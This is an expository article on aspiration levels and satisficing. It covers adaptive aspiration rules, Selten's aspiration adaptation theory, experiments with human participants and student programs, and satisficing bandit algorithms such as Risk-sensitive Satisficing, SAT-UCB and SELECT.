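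In a slow decline, comparison with peers can make the shortfall keep growing instead of stopping at *d*/α. This happens when one unit's results slip while its peers' results hold steady, because the gap between them widens every period and pushes the unit's aspiration level up harder each time. If all the units slip together, the gap does not widen, and the shortfall stops at *d*/α as before.

Relative levels may also be useful when nothing is declining. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (2025) concludes that the best absolute target is lower in more uncertain environments, while the best target relative to the average is always above it.

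There is little evidence on whether real organisations' aspiration levels change with their results. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration–Exploitation* cites a 2012 review that found only a few studies of this question.

Van Baal's shopping experiment provides more detailed estimates for individuals. A model with a limit that adjusts to prices fitted the data better than one with a constant limit. Shoppers could return to any seller they had visited, so the limit followed the lowest price they had found, not the latest one. This protects them from the slow slide described above. If each new seller charges more than the last, the first price is still available and the limit stays near it. A firm with shrinking profits lacks this protection because it cannot return to an earlier year's profit.

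The shoppers also became slightly more demanding at each step, whatever the prices. If the lowest known price stayed at 250 euros, the average limit would eventually settle at just under 230 euros, according to van Baal's equation. Like Lant's managers, the shoppers wanted a slightly better result than they had been able to get.

These shoppers seemed to raise their standards about twice as fast as they lowered them (see the house-seller discussion). This difference would keep an agent's level above its average result. Suppose results are 4 or 8 with equal probability, and the level moves 78% of the way up to a better result but only 35% of the way down to a worse one. The level then averages about 6.8, while the results average 6. When results decline steadily, only the downward speed matters, so an agent that lowers its level slowly has a larger shortfall and is more likely to notice the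 decline.

Van Baal points out that the ratio of the two speeds, 2.2, is close to a well-known estimate of how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. However, the experiment did not test why the limits moved, and the difference in speeds could be due to chance under the more cautious of two statistical tests.

Among shoppers who gave up without buying, finding a price one euro lower tended to reduce the limit by more than two euros, which made the available prices less acceptable to them. The moving-average rule cannot produce this overshoot because it keeps α at or below 1.

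### Levels for improvement

A manager may judge a proposal by how much it would improve performance rather than by the performance it would produce. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) applies the moving-average rule to these changes in performance, so the aspiration level is the improvement a manager expects from a new option. After repeated declines in performance, the level can become negative, and the manager will then accept an option that makes things worse.

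Suppose the level applies to changes in performance and starts at 0, α is 0.5, and performance drops by 0.08. The new level is −0.04, so the manager will now accept a further loss of 0.04. If that loss occurs, the level stays at −0.04 and the same loss is acceptable again. A steady decline of *d* per period leaves a shortfall of *d*/α when the level applies to results, but the shortfall disappears when the level applies to changes, because the agent comes to expect the decline.

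Wall simulated organisations that each made twelve yes-or-no decisions. Four managers controlled three decisions each and could judge the effect of a new option only roughly. In each of 250 periods, a manager examined options one at a time, starting with those closest to current practice, and took the first that met the aspiration level. A manager who found nothing acceptable gradually became willing to examine more options. Wall compared these managers with others who accepted only options that promised an improvement, which amounts to an aspiration level fixed at zero. These other managers examined either two or six options per period.

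The table shows average performance in the last period, as a share of the best possible, and how often the organisation changed something. In "linked" tasks, each manager's results also depend to a medium degree on the other managers' decisions.

| Managers' level | Performance, separate tasks | Performance, linked tasks | Periods with a change, linked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to results | 99.3% | 85.5% | 59.8% |
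| Fixed at zero, two options | 95.1% | 89.0% | 10.9% |
| Fixed at zero, six options | 99.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% |

With separate tasks, the adapting level rose at first, when improvements were easy to find, and then fell to about zero. With linked tasks, it swung above and below zero. Managers assumed their colleagues would change nothing, so the colleagues' changes led to unexpected losses. Those losses lowered the level and made further losses acceptable.

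Later improvements raised the level again, so the organisations did not spiral downward. When tasks were linked, organisations with adapting levels found the best combination of decisions in 9.8% of runs, compared with 6.8% and 4.9% for the others. A manager who never accepts a loss can get stuck with a combination that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better.

When tasks were linked, the adapting managers also came to examine about five options each, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the aspiration level. The managers with a fixed level and six options changed things even more often and did worst of all, so much of the instability probably comes from the wide search rather than the falling level.

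### Habituation in simulated learners

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want, when both habits make them unhappy. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning and gave them an internal reward with up to three parts:

*w*₁·*r* + *w*₂·(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃·(*r* − ρ).

The first part is the actual reward, *r*. The second compares the reward with *Q*, the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, so an expected reward counts for less. This is habituation, and *Q* follows experience much as a moving-average level does. The third part compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each part counts, but Dubey and colleagues judged every agent by the actual reward it collected.

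In the simplest test, agents had 2,500 steps to find food on a grid of 49 squares, and collected one point for every step they spent on the food. Agents that learned from the actual reward alone averaged 1,322 points, while those that learned only by comparing the reward with an aspiration level of 0.9 averaged 2,097. An empty square gave a reward of 0, which was 0.9 below the aspiration level. The comparing agents therefore gave the empty squares they had visited lower values than squares they had not yet tried, which led them to explore. Habituation alone made little difference; agents that used it averaged 1,447 points.

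Habituation was more useful when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents that learned from actual reward collected 840 points, those with habituation 1,483, those with comparison 2,669, and those with both 2,846. Dubey and colleagues explain this with a corridor of four squares. An agent that learns from actual reward comes to value the food square at up to 100, because it expects to keep eating there. Comparison keeps this value to at most 5, and adding habituation lowers it to about 1. When the food disappears, the first agent keeps returning to the empty square for a long time, while the others soon search elsewhere.

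On a larger grid, where agents restarted from another square after each meal, comparison sometimes led them to avoid the food, because eating returned them to squares they had learned to rate as failures. Adding habituation or lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through prevented this.

In another test, the agents chose among ten options whose average payoffs changed constantly. Agents with a fixed aspiration level did worse than agents with none, and agents whose level rose a little at every step did best. When all ten options were nearly equally good, comparing payoffs with an aspiration level left the agents dissatisfied without improving their choices.

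So a level may need to fall in one environment and rise in another. Dubey and colleagues tried many levels and schedules for each environment and kept the best. Their results show that a well-chosen level helps, but not that an agent would find one from its own experience.

The moving-average rule might do badly on the first grid. The shortest route to the food takes about 12 steps. If an agent with an α of 0.2 met only empty squares on the way, its level would fall from 0.9 to 0.06 before it arrived. Stepping on one of the grid's poison squares, which deduct a point, would then lower the level to about −0.15, and the agent would count every empty square as a success. Dubey and colleagues note that an agent with a level of −0.1 would keep returning to empty squares and most likely never find the food.

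## Aspiration adaptation theory: several goals at once

An agent with several goals has to choose which aspiration level to change, as well as whether to raise each level, lower it or keep it unchanged, as an agent with a single level does. For example, a firm that cannot reach both its profit goal and its market-share goal may be able to reach either one by lowering the other.

In 1962, the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a procedure in German for such choices. Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) gave a more formal account in English. The procedure adjusts the aspiration levels while the agent is still planning, whereas the moving-average rule changes a level after a result comes in.

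### Goals without a common scale

Economists usually assume that a person can combine all goals into one measure, called utility, and choose the option with the most of it. This requires an exchange rate between goals, such as the amount of profit that one point of market share is worth. Selten's theory is about agents that have no such rate. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) illustrates the problem with an offer of 10,000 euros for the last month of your life. That month is hard to price because you cannot know what it will be like. A more ordinary example is choosing a house by price, distance from work and local schools, which few people do with a formula.

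Selten also had a technical reason for doing without utility. In a 2011 lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he argued that the standard theory requires a person's preferences and probability judgements to be consistent, and that checking this is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems in a manageable time as they grow. Selten concluded that human beings cannot meet the requirement, but nobody has proved that fast methods are impossible. His conclusion is also too strong for small decisions, where a person can compare every judgement with the others, though it is more plausible for a firm with dozens of products and goals.

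In Selten's theory, each goal variable has a scale of steps, such as $1 million, $2 million and so on for profit. An aspiration level is a combination of one step from each scale, for instance a profit of at least $2 million and a market share of at least 10%. All possible combinations form the aspiration grid. The agent does not know at the start which combinations are feasible. It can only pick one and find out whether any plan would achieve it.

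The agent also has an urgency order, which ranks the goal variables by how much it wants to raise each one next, and a retreat variable, which it lowers when it cannot achieve a combination. Both can vary across the grid. A firm might put profit first when profits are low and market share first when they are high.

### Climbing and retreating

An agent that starts from a feasible combination tries to raise the most urgent variable by one step. If that is not feasible, it tries the next most urgent. When it cannot raise any of them, it stops and carries out the plan. An agent that starts from an infeasible combination lowers the retreat variable one step at a time until the combination is feasible, then raises variables in the same way.

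Suppose a coffee roaster is setting goals for the coming year. The table shows which combinations of profit and market share are feasible. Both goals are thresholds, so a plan that achieves one combination also achieves every combination with lower figures. The roaster cannot see the table but can check one cell at a time.

| Profit | 10% share | 15% share | 20% share | 25% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
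| $6 million | no | no | no | no | no |
| $5 million | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| $4 million | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| $3 million | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| $2 million | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $1 million | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Profit is the more urgent variable throughout, and market share is the retreat variable. If the roaster starts from $2 million and 10%, it raises profit to $3 million, then $4 million, then $5 million. A profit of $6 million is infeasible, so the roaster raises market share to 15%. A share of 20% is infeasible at that profit, so the roaster stops at $5 million and 15%.

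Now suppose the roaster starts from a profit of $3 million and a market share of 30%, which is infeasible. It lowers market share to 25%, which is still infeasible, and then to 20%, which is feasible. It can then raise profit to $4 million. From there, neither a profit of $5 million nor a 25% share is feasible, so it stops at $4 million and 20%. The market and the roaster's priorities are the same in both cases, but the final plans differ because the starting points do.

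The grid has four possible resting points: $5 million in profit with a 15% market share, $4 million with 20%, $2 million with 25% and $1 million with 30%. None of them beats another on both goals. Someone who knew how much profit they would trade for a point of market share would compare all four, but the roaster stops at whichever it reaches first.

With only one goal, the procedure would climb to the highest feasible step, which is almost the same as maximising. Selten's agents are therefore more ambitious than a satisficer that stops at the first acceptable option. They keep raising their aspiration levels as long as they don't have to lower the level for another goal, but they never weigh one goal against another.

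The procedure also needs few checks. Five goals with ten steps each make 100,000 combinations, but an agent that starts from a feasible one needs at most 45 further checks. Each scale has at most nine higher steps, and the agent never has to check a step twice, because a step that is infeasible now will still be infeasible after the agent has raised its other goals.

### Risk without probabilities

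Selten's theory handles risk by making security one of the goal variables. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million and has $10 million of its own capital. If borrowers who default repay nothing, the bank stays solvent as long as no more than 10% of the loans default. This maximum default rate can serve as a goal variable, where a higher rate means more security. To raise it to 12%, the bank would need another $2 million of capital or a smaller loan book. The bank can check whether either change is compatible with its profit goal without knowing how likely a 12% default rate is.

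Profit needs similar treatment because it also depends on how many borrowers default. For example, the bank can set a goal for the profit it would make if the default rate stayed at or below 3%. Selten used goal variables like these in an experiment on investment with rare crises.

Selten argued that people find it much easier to choose the worst case they will plan for than to judge the probability of every case. The bank only has to sort events into those it will consider and those it will ignore. That still involves a rough judgement of likelihood, since a bank that ignores default rates above 12% presumably thinks they are unlikely. The procedure also gives security no special protection. If the maximum default rate is the retreat variable, the bank lowers it whenever it cannot meet all its goals at once.

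### A monopoly over 50 periods

Selten called the theory a "useful point of departure" that experiments would probably have to modify (quoted in Rosenfeld and Kraus). It was difficult to test for a long time because experimenters cannot normally see people's goals. In *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012) had participants state their goals in software. Each of the 63 participants ran a simulated company with no competitors for 50 periods, and their pay rose with their total profit. They knew which quantities affected which others and where effects were delayed, but had no figures for these effects.

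Participants chose goal variables from a list that included profit, product quality, brand awareness and unit cost, and set an aspiration level for each. The software then showed whether the combination was feasible and whether they could improve on it. Selten compared this to top managers who set goals and ask their departments whether the goals are feasible. Participants could change their goals or levels at any time, and nothing forced them to follow the theory.

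In his lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Selten reported that 92% of the sets of goals with which participants ended a period had more than one variable. For these cases he tested three hypotheses:

- If the aspiration level is feasible and can be improved, the person raises the level of exactly one goal variable.
- If it is infeasible, the person lowers the level of exactly one.
- If it is feasible and cannot be improved, the person carries out the plan and moves on to the next period.

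Selten measured a hypothesis's predictive success by taking its hit rate, the share of cases in which people do what it predicts, and subtracting the share of all possible responses that it allows. The subtraction is needed because a hypothesis that allows almost any behaviour will nearly always be right. One that allows every response scores zero. With two goals that can each go up, go down or stay the same, there are nine possible responses, and only two of them raise one goal and leave the other unchanged. If a hypothesis allowed only those two, and 90% of people's responses were among them, its predictive success would be 90% minus 22%, or 68 percentage points.

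Selten described the hit rates in both this experiment and the investment experiment as quite high, and the predictive success as high compared with other experimental studies. However, the hypotheses concern how many levels people change, not which ones, so someone who changed one level at random each time would satisfy them. The results therefore support the idea that people adjust one goal at a time, but not that they have a settled urgency order. The software may have encouraged people to adjust goals this way, because it supplied exactly the information the procedure requires.

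The choice of goals mattered for profit. Selten called a set of goals adequate if it let the participant control current profit, investment in quality and brand awareness. A participant who watched only current profit could increase it by neglecting quality, but would lose customers later. Participants who used adequate goals in more periods tended to earn more. The most successful participant used them in every period and earned over 94% of the optimum, which Selten calculated from the model's exact equations.

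That figure is for the best of 63 people, so it shows what is possible with this method rather than what is typical. Selten and colleagues also found that people who kept the same goal variables earned more. Neither correlation proves that the goals caused the profit. Participants who understood the market better may have chosen good goals early and had no reason to change them.

### Programs that people write

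Artificial agents may follow the same pattern if their programmers do. Rosenfeld and Kraus investigated this in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* by studying programs that computer science students had written for two tasks. In one, 41 programs had to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each store visit cost 15, and a program could return to any store it had already visited.

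The best strategy is to stop once the lowest price found is below 789. When the lowest price is 789, one more visit has about a one in seven chance of finding a lower one, and the average saving if it does is about 103. The expected saving is therefore 15, which equals the cost of the visit. Fourteen students had to write programs that performed as well as possible, and 27 had to write programs that imitated how they would shop themselves. The average total costs were 828 and 835, a difference that could be due to chance. The best strategy has an average total cost of 789.

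Three judges examined the programs and, on average, found elements of aspiration adaptation theory in about 30 of the 41. These programs bought at once if the price was below some limit. Otherwise they visited a fixed maximum number of stores and took the cheapest offer. Rosenfeld and Kraus treat the number of stores as another goal variable and the final purchase as a retreat. But a shopper with a single aspiration level and a deadline would behave the same way, so this is weak evidence for a theory of several goals.

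The other task was closer to the theory. Fifty-seven programs set the price and quality of a monopolist's product for 50 periods. The students knew the profit formula except for two constants, which a program could have worked out from its first results. None did, and the average profit was 32% below the optimum, although the best program came within 5% of it.

The judges found elements of the theory in about 44 of these 57 programs because those programs dealt with price and quality one at a time. Only about 22 of them searched for good values of both. The rest searched for a good value of one and set the other by a fixed rule, a case that Rosenfeld and Kraus themselves call trivial. The judges also had trouble telling a search from a fixed rule. One judge counted 9 programs that searched for a price and then for a quality, while another counted 23.

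Price and quality also differ from goals in Selten's sense. The firm sets them rather than wanting them as results, and a formula connected them to profit, so a program could have traded one off against the other. Rosenfeld and Kraus acknowledge both differences and present their work as a generalisation of the theory.

In their longer study, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked other people, most of them with little or no programming experience, to describe their strategies in words. Five judges found that about 28 of the 53 strategies for buying the television fitted the theory, a smaller share than among the programs. They found that 15 of the 20 strategies for the monopoly fitted it. People therefore tend to handle price and quality one at a time even when they are not writing a program.

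Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011) concede in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning* that human judges may see the pattern they are looking for. This time they used decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, to identify people's strategies for buying the television, and again found that most matched the theory. They also tried to predict what people would do in simulated negotiations over a job offer and a tobacco treaty. Standard learning methods predicted poorly, but did significantly better with added statistics on how people adapt their aspirations. This improvement is stronger evidence than the judges' verdicts because the predictions could have turned out wrong.

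The theory fits bargaining in one respect, because each concession is a retreat to a lower aspiration level. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) models haggling over a price in this way and defines a fair outcome by the two sides' aspiration levels rather than by the price alone.

These results support using the theory in programs that have to predict or imitate people, but not in programs that have to perform well. The average monopoly program lost almost a third of the available profit, and Rosenfeld and Kraus point out that the theory offers no guarantee of near-optimal results.

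### Where the urgency order comes from

The procedure needs an urgency order but does not supply one, and the order can determine the outcome. When the roaster starts from $2 million and 10% and puts profit first, it ends at $5 million and 15%. If it put market share first, it would raise its share to 25% and then be unable to raise either goal further, leaving profit at $2 million. The order therefore settles a trade-off between $3 million of profit and ten points of market share, although the roaster never compared the two.

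The choice of retreat variable has a similar effect. Starting from a profit of $3 million and a market share of 30%, the roaster gave up market share and reached $4 million and 20%. If it had given up profit instead, it would have stopped at $1 million and 30%.

People may largely agree on the order in a familiar kind of problem. About 37 of the 57 monopoly programs dealt with price first, and only about 2 dealt with quality first. Aspiration adaptation theory does not explain this agreement, so Rosenfeld and Kraus advise designers who want to simulate people to discover the order in a small pilot study. A pilot study does not help a designer whose agent should pursue its goals well rather than imitate people. To choose the order sensibly, that designer needs some idea of how much one goal is worth in terms of another.

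The order can also change from one grid point to the next, which makes the theory hard to refute. An observer who sees only where an agent started and stopped can usually find some order that leads from one to the other. To predict where an agent will stop, the observer has to learn the agent's order in advance.

### Starting points and bad years

Selten suggested that an agent may start from the previous period's level. If the roaster's level last year was $2 million in profit and a 25% market share, it stops at once because it can raise neither figure. It could double its profit to $4 million by giving up five points of market share, but it will not discover this because the procedure never lowers a feasible level.

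People do not always accept such a resting point. *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), an earlier report on the monopoly experiment, describes participants whose aspiration levels hardly changed for several periods. These participants tended to earn more than the others, but some departed from the theory to look for a more profitable resting point. They could tell whether they had found one because they were trying to maximise a single quantity, total profit. An agent whose goals have no common scale could find another resting point but could not tell whether it was better.

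Because the roaster starts from last year's level, a temporary setback can also have a lasting effect. Suppose it has settled at $4 million and 20%, and then, for one year, the highest feasible profit at every market share falls by $1 million. Its old level is now infeasible, so it retreats to a share of 15%, where $4 million is still feasible. The next year the market recovers. The roaster starts from $4 million and 15%, raises profit, the more urgent variable, to $5 million, and stops there because a 20% share is not feasible at that profit.

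The market is back to normal, but the roaster now aims for five points less market share and $1 million more profit than before. Nobody decided to make this trade. The roaster followed the rules at every step, and its priorities never changed, yet its aspirations drifted from the retreat variable toward the most urgent one. If the retreat variable were a safety margin, one bad year could leave the firm with a smaller margin long after conditions had recovered.

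### Whether the agent can check feasibility

In the monopoly experiment, the software contained the exact model of the market, so its feasibility checks were always correct. A real manager has to ask other people or experiment. A department that will have to meet a goal has a reason to call it infeasible, and the manager may never learn that it was feasible, because the firm then carries out a more modest plan and succeeds. If the department promises too much, the resulting shortfall reveals the mistake.

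The chance of an error also grows with each check in a climb. The roaster's route from $2 million and 10% to $5 million and 15% takes seven checks, including one of the starting point. If each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are right is 48%. A single error can greatly change the result. If the roaster wrongly concluded at the start that $3 million was infeasible, and never checked again, it would end up at $2 million and 25%.

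The students' programs also suggest that retreat depends on what people believe is feasible. Rosenfeld and Kraus think the students wrongly saw some goals in the television problem as infeasible, and so made their programs retreat. The students saw no such obstacle in the monopoly problem, where only about five programs went back to revise a value they had already set.

An agent that learns by trial and error can often check whether a combination of goals is feasible only by trying to achieve it. If it fails, the combination may be infeasible, or the agent may not yet have learned how to achieve it. A delivery program that misses its goals for speed and fuel use in its first week might meet both after a month of practice, but if it relaxes its goals after the first week, it may never get that practice.

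## Satisficing algorithms and the cost of a wrong level

A delivery program that has to find out by trial whether its aspiration level is feasible faces a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. The options are called arms, after the levers on slot machines, so each of the three delivery routes is an arm.

The usual aim is to keep regret low, but if an agent starts with no information about the rewards, its regret grows without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. Poor early results from an arm may be due to chance, so the agent has to keep trying that arm, though less and less often.

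An aspiration level, usually written *S* in this field, makes the task easier because the agent can stop exploring once it has found an arm whose average reward is at least *S*. Because *S* applies to the average, a single bad result does not rule an arm out. But somebody has to choose *S* before anyone knows the arms' average rewards.

### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

Risk-sensitive Satisficing, or RS, is a rule that Tatsuji Takahashi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It gives each arm the value

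share of past trials × (average reward so far − *S*),

and the agent always picks the arm with the highest value.

Suppose an agent has given arm A 90% of its trials, with an average reward of 0.6, and arm B 10%, with an average of 0.5. If *S* is 0.7, A has a value of 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.09 and B has a value of 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.02. The agent therefore tries B, which has the lower average but also less evidence against it. If *S* is 0.55, the values are 0.045 and −0.005, and the agent stays with A. The agent takes risks only while neither arm meets its level, much as a bird may gamble only when it is short of food.

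When several arms meet the level, the rule favours the one with the longer record. In an example from *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, *S* is 0.3, one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another has averaged 0.6 over two, and the agent picks the first. This protects it from arms that had a lucky start, but if the second arm's true average is 0.6, the agent gives up a third of the reward it could have had.

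The rule is easier to understand if each arm's value is multiplied by the total number of trials, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Each new reward *r* then changes the chosen arm's value by *r* − *S*. On average, an arm whose true average is above *S* gains value each time the agent picks it, while an arm below *S* loses value and eventually falls behind another arm. An agent that always picked the arm with the highest average so far could instead stay with a mediocre arm forever because the best one had a bad start.

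*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* proves that if any arm pays more than *S*, an RS agent eventually chooses only such arms.

### A level between the best and the second best

As with the delivery routes, satisficing is the same as maximising if *S* lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms. The same paper argues that regret then stays finite however long the agent continues. If the two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and *S* is halfway between them, its formula gives an upper limit of about 10 on total regret. If the averages are 0.501 and 0.499, the limit is about 500, because the agent needs far more trials to tell the arms apart.

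According to a footnote, the derivation treats trials as independent when they are not, so the exact limits may be wrong, although regret stayed below them in simulations. The main conclusion has other support, however. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) builds on a 2013 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who showed that an agent can keep its regret bounded if it knows a value that separates the best arm from the rest.

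The table shows what happens to an RS agent in the long run at different levels, when the two arms pay 0.6 and 0.5.

| *S* | Long-run behaviour | Regret per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Settles on either arm | 0 or 100 |
| 0.55 | Settles on the better arm | 0, after a total of about 10 at most |
| 0.7 | Picks the better arm 67% of the time | 33 |
| 1.0 | Picks the better arm 56% of the time | 44 |

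When no arm meets the level, the agent keeps switching, and the shares of trials move toward the point where all the arms have equal values and each arm's share is inversely proportional to its shortfall from the level. With *S* at 0.7, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, so the better arm gets two-thirds of the trials. Raising *S* brings the ratio of the shortfalls closer to 1, which brings the agent closer to choosing at random.

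RS still performs better than the simple satisficing policy when the level is impossible to reach. With a level of 90%, RS would send two-thirds of the 100 daily parcels by the river road and deliver 70 on time instead of 57, which cuts the regret from 23 to 10.

Placing *S* in the gap requires knowing roughly what the best arm's average reward is, which is much of what the agent is trying to learn. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* calls having such a level a type of "cheating", though the agent must still find out which arm is the best. The paper also suggests finding the gap by giving several agents progressively higher levels. If one agent succeeds and the agent with the next higher level fails, the best arm's average lies between their levels. But the agents with the wrong levels use up trials too.

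A single level may also not suit every case an agent meets. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) extended RS to problems where rewards depend on the features of each case. In one test, an agent used descriptions of mushrooms to decide whether to eat them. The reward was 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 on average for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for leaving a mushroom alone. The right level is between 0 and 5 for edible mushrooms and between −15 and 0 for poisonous ones, so no level is right for both.

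Minami and colleagues used a level of 4 throughout. Their agent had less regret than one standard maximising algorithm, and less than another in the early steps. In a second test, on recommending jokes, the regret of all three algorithms grew linearly. The researchers also made artificial data in which one level was right in every case. In two of the three data sets, agents with exactly that level took longer to settle than agents with a slightly lower one, possibly because errors in the estimated rewards can make a good arm appear to fall short of the level.

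### The level as a belief about neglected arms

In November 2026, Shinriki and colleagues published another way to read the RS formula. Adding *S* to every arm's value leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the value into an estimate of the arm's reward:

estimate = (1 − share) × *S* + share × average so far.

A Bayesian estimate has the same form, because it combines a prior belief with data. Here the prior is that every arm yields *S*, and its weight equals the number of trials of the other arms. In the example with *S* at 0.7, the estimates are 0.61 for arm A and 0.68 for arm B. B looks better because its estimate still consists mostly of the aspiration level.

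Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to Bayesian reasoning is only formal. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't return to its prior belief about an arm just because it has been trying other arms, but an RS agent does. The researchers demonstrated this with *S* set to 0.6 and two arms that yielded 0.2 and 0.8. The agent alternated between the arms for 100 trials and then chose freely. By the formula, its estimate for the poor arm is about 0.4 after 100 trials. If the agent doesn't try that arm again, the estimate rises to 0.58 by trial 1,000, although the agent still has all its data on the arm.

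This does no harm while the better arm keeps the agent satisfied. But suppose someone raises *S* to 0.9. The estimate for the poor arm rises to about 0.87, while the estimate for the good arm is about 0.81. The agent immediately returns to an arm that failed in 80% of its trials. Changing the level therefore changes both how the agent judges the arm it is using and what it expects from every arm it has neglected.

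Shinriki and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether animals do the same. If researchers raised an animal's aspiration level by making it hungrier, its valuation of abandoned feeding places should move toward the new level. Two rival models with explicit forgetting predict that the valuation would return to a fixed default instead. Nobody has yet compared the RS prediction with behavioural data.

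### Lowering a level that is too high

Shinriki and colleagues also measured how an impossible level affects regret in a bandit with eight arms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and they drew its probability of success at random for each of 1,000 runs. With *S* halfway between the two best arms, RS had low regret. With *S* at 1.0, regret grew linearly because no arm succeeds every time, so none could reach that level.

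They then added a rule that lowers *S* according to the evidence. At each step, the agent finds the arm with the best average so far and asks how strongly the results of every other arm count against its being better. The less conclusive the evidence, the further above the best average the level stays. Let *m* be the best average, *m*ⱼ the average of another arm *j*, *n*ⱼ the number of trials of that arm, and *D*ⱼ a standard measure of how different success rates of *m*ⱼ and *m* are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then

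τⱼ = exp(−*n*ⱼ·*D*ⱼ) and *S*ⱼ = *m* + (*m* − *m*ⱼ)·τⱼ/(1 − τⱼ).

The agent uses the largest *S*ⱼ, or the original level if that is lower.

Suppose an agent has two arms, which average 0.6 and 0.5, and its original level is 1.0. After 10 trials of the weaker arm, the level is still 1.0 because 10 results are too few to justify lowering it. It falls to about 0.66 after 50 trials and 0.61 after 100. The agent explores widely at first, then increasingly chooses the better arm. In the eight-arm simulations, this rule produced lower regret than holding *S* at 1.0.

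Unlike the moving-average rule, this one starts each calculation from the original level instead of the last adjusted one, so the level can go back up if new evidence suggests that a neglected arm is better. The level also stays above the best average so far, so a few bad results from one arm cannot pull it down to a mediocre standard. However, the rule never raises the level above where it began, so it cannot correct an original level that was too low. Starting at 1.0 avoids that problem, but an agent that starts there and lowers its level to just above the best arm it can find is effectively a maximiser.

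### SAT-UCB and regret measured against the level

SAT-UCB, an algorithm by Michel and colleagues, ignores an impossible level instead of lowering it. If some arm's average so far is at least *S*, the agent picks such an arm. If none is, the agent calculates an optimistic estimate for each arm, its average plus a margin for uncertainty, and chooses at random among the arms whose estimates reach *S*. If no estimate reaches *S*, it picks the arm with the highest estimate, as UCB1, a standard maximising algorithm, always does. With an impossible level, the agent's regret therefore grows only logarithmically, much as if it had no level.

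Michel and colleagues also measure performance against the level itself. Their *S*-regret after *T* trials is

Σ max(*S* − μ(*t*), 0),

where μ(*t*) is the true average of the arm chosen in trial *t* and the sum runs over all *T* trials. It is the accumulated shortfall, and good choices can't make up for bad ones. They proved that if at least one arm pays more than *S*, the *S*-regret of SAT-UCB stays below a constant that does not depend on *T*. This corrected an earlier claim that it had to grow logarithmically.

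In one experiment, 20 arms had mean rewards from 0 to 0.95, and four of them met the level *S* of 0.8. SAT-UCB's *S*-regret levelled off, while UCB1's kept growing because UCB1 continued to test arms below 0.8. With *S* at 1.0, which no arm reached, SAT-UCB did slightly worse than UCB1 on ordinary regret, mainly because of its random choices early on.

A simpler version, SAT-UCB+, leaves out the random choices and did better in these experiments, but nobody has proved that its *S*-regret stays constant, and a reviewer found a mistake in an earlier attempted proof. In the eight-arm simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ when *S* was halfway between the two best arms. RS with the adjustable level also had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ when *S* started at 1.0.

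*S*-regret adds up shortfalls from the aspiration level, so it does not measure whether that level is too low. Constant *S*-regret is therefore a guarantee only about meeting the standard, which can be a poor one.

The constant can also be very large. For SAT-UCB, the proven limit grows when *S* is only just below the best option and when other options are only just below *S*. The second case always arises when the options form a continuum, such as all possible prices, because some will be arbitrarily close to *S*. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) removes the dependence on options just below *S* with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks one of the options that algorithm tried, and keeps using that option until the evidence no longer supports its meeting *S*. Then it starts a new round. Its limit still depends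 on how far the best option exceeds *S*, and for several kinds of bandit no algorithm could do much better.

Feng and colleagues showed that SELECT, although its average *S*-regret is constant, has a small but significant chance of very large losses. They designed a variant that makes such losses much less likely and keeps the average *S*-regret constant.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends their earlier work to agents with limited resources, such as a retailer that wants products to be in stock 90% of the time but has a fixed purchasing budget. A policy that the retailer can afford on average may still exhaust the budget early through bad luck, leaving every later period below the 90% level. Their algorithm reserves part of the budget to guard against this, and its average *S*-regret stays constant as long as some affordable policy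 meets the level.

### One target for many states

In a bandit, a choice has no effect on the situation the agent faces next. Most tasks involve a sequence of situations, or states, and a designer may know what return the agent should collect over a whole episode without knowing what would be good enough in each state. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, derive a level for each state from a single overall one, written with the Hebrew letter aleph:

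ℵ(*s*) = β·ℵ_G + (1 − β)·max *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here ℵ_G is the return the agent should achieve over the episode, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its current estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. The weight β is (ℵ_G − *V*_G)/ℵ_G, limited to between 0 and 1, where *V*_G is the average return over the last 100 episodes.

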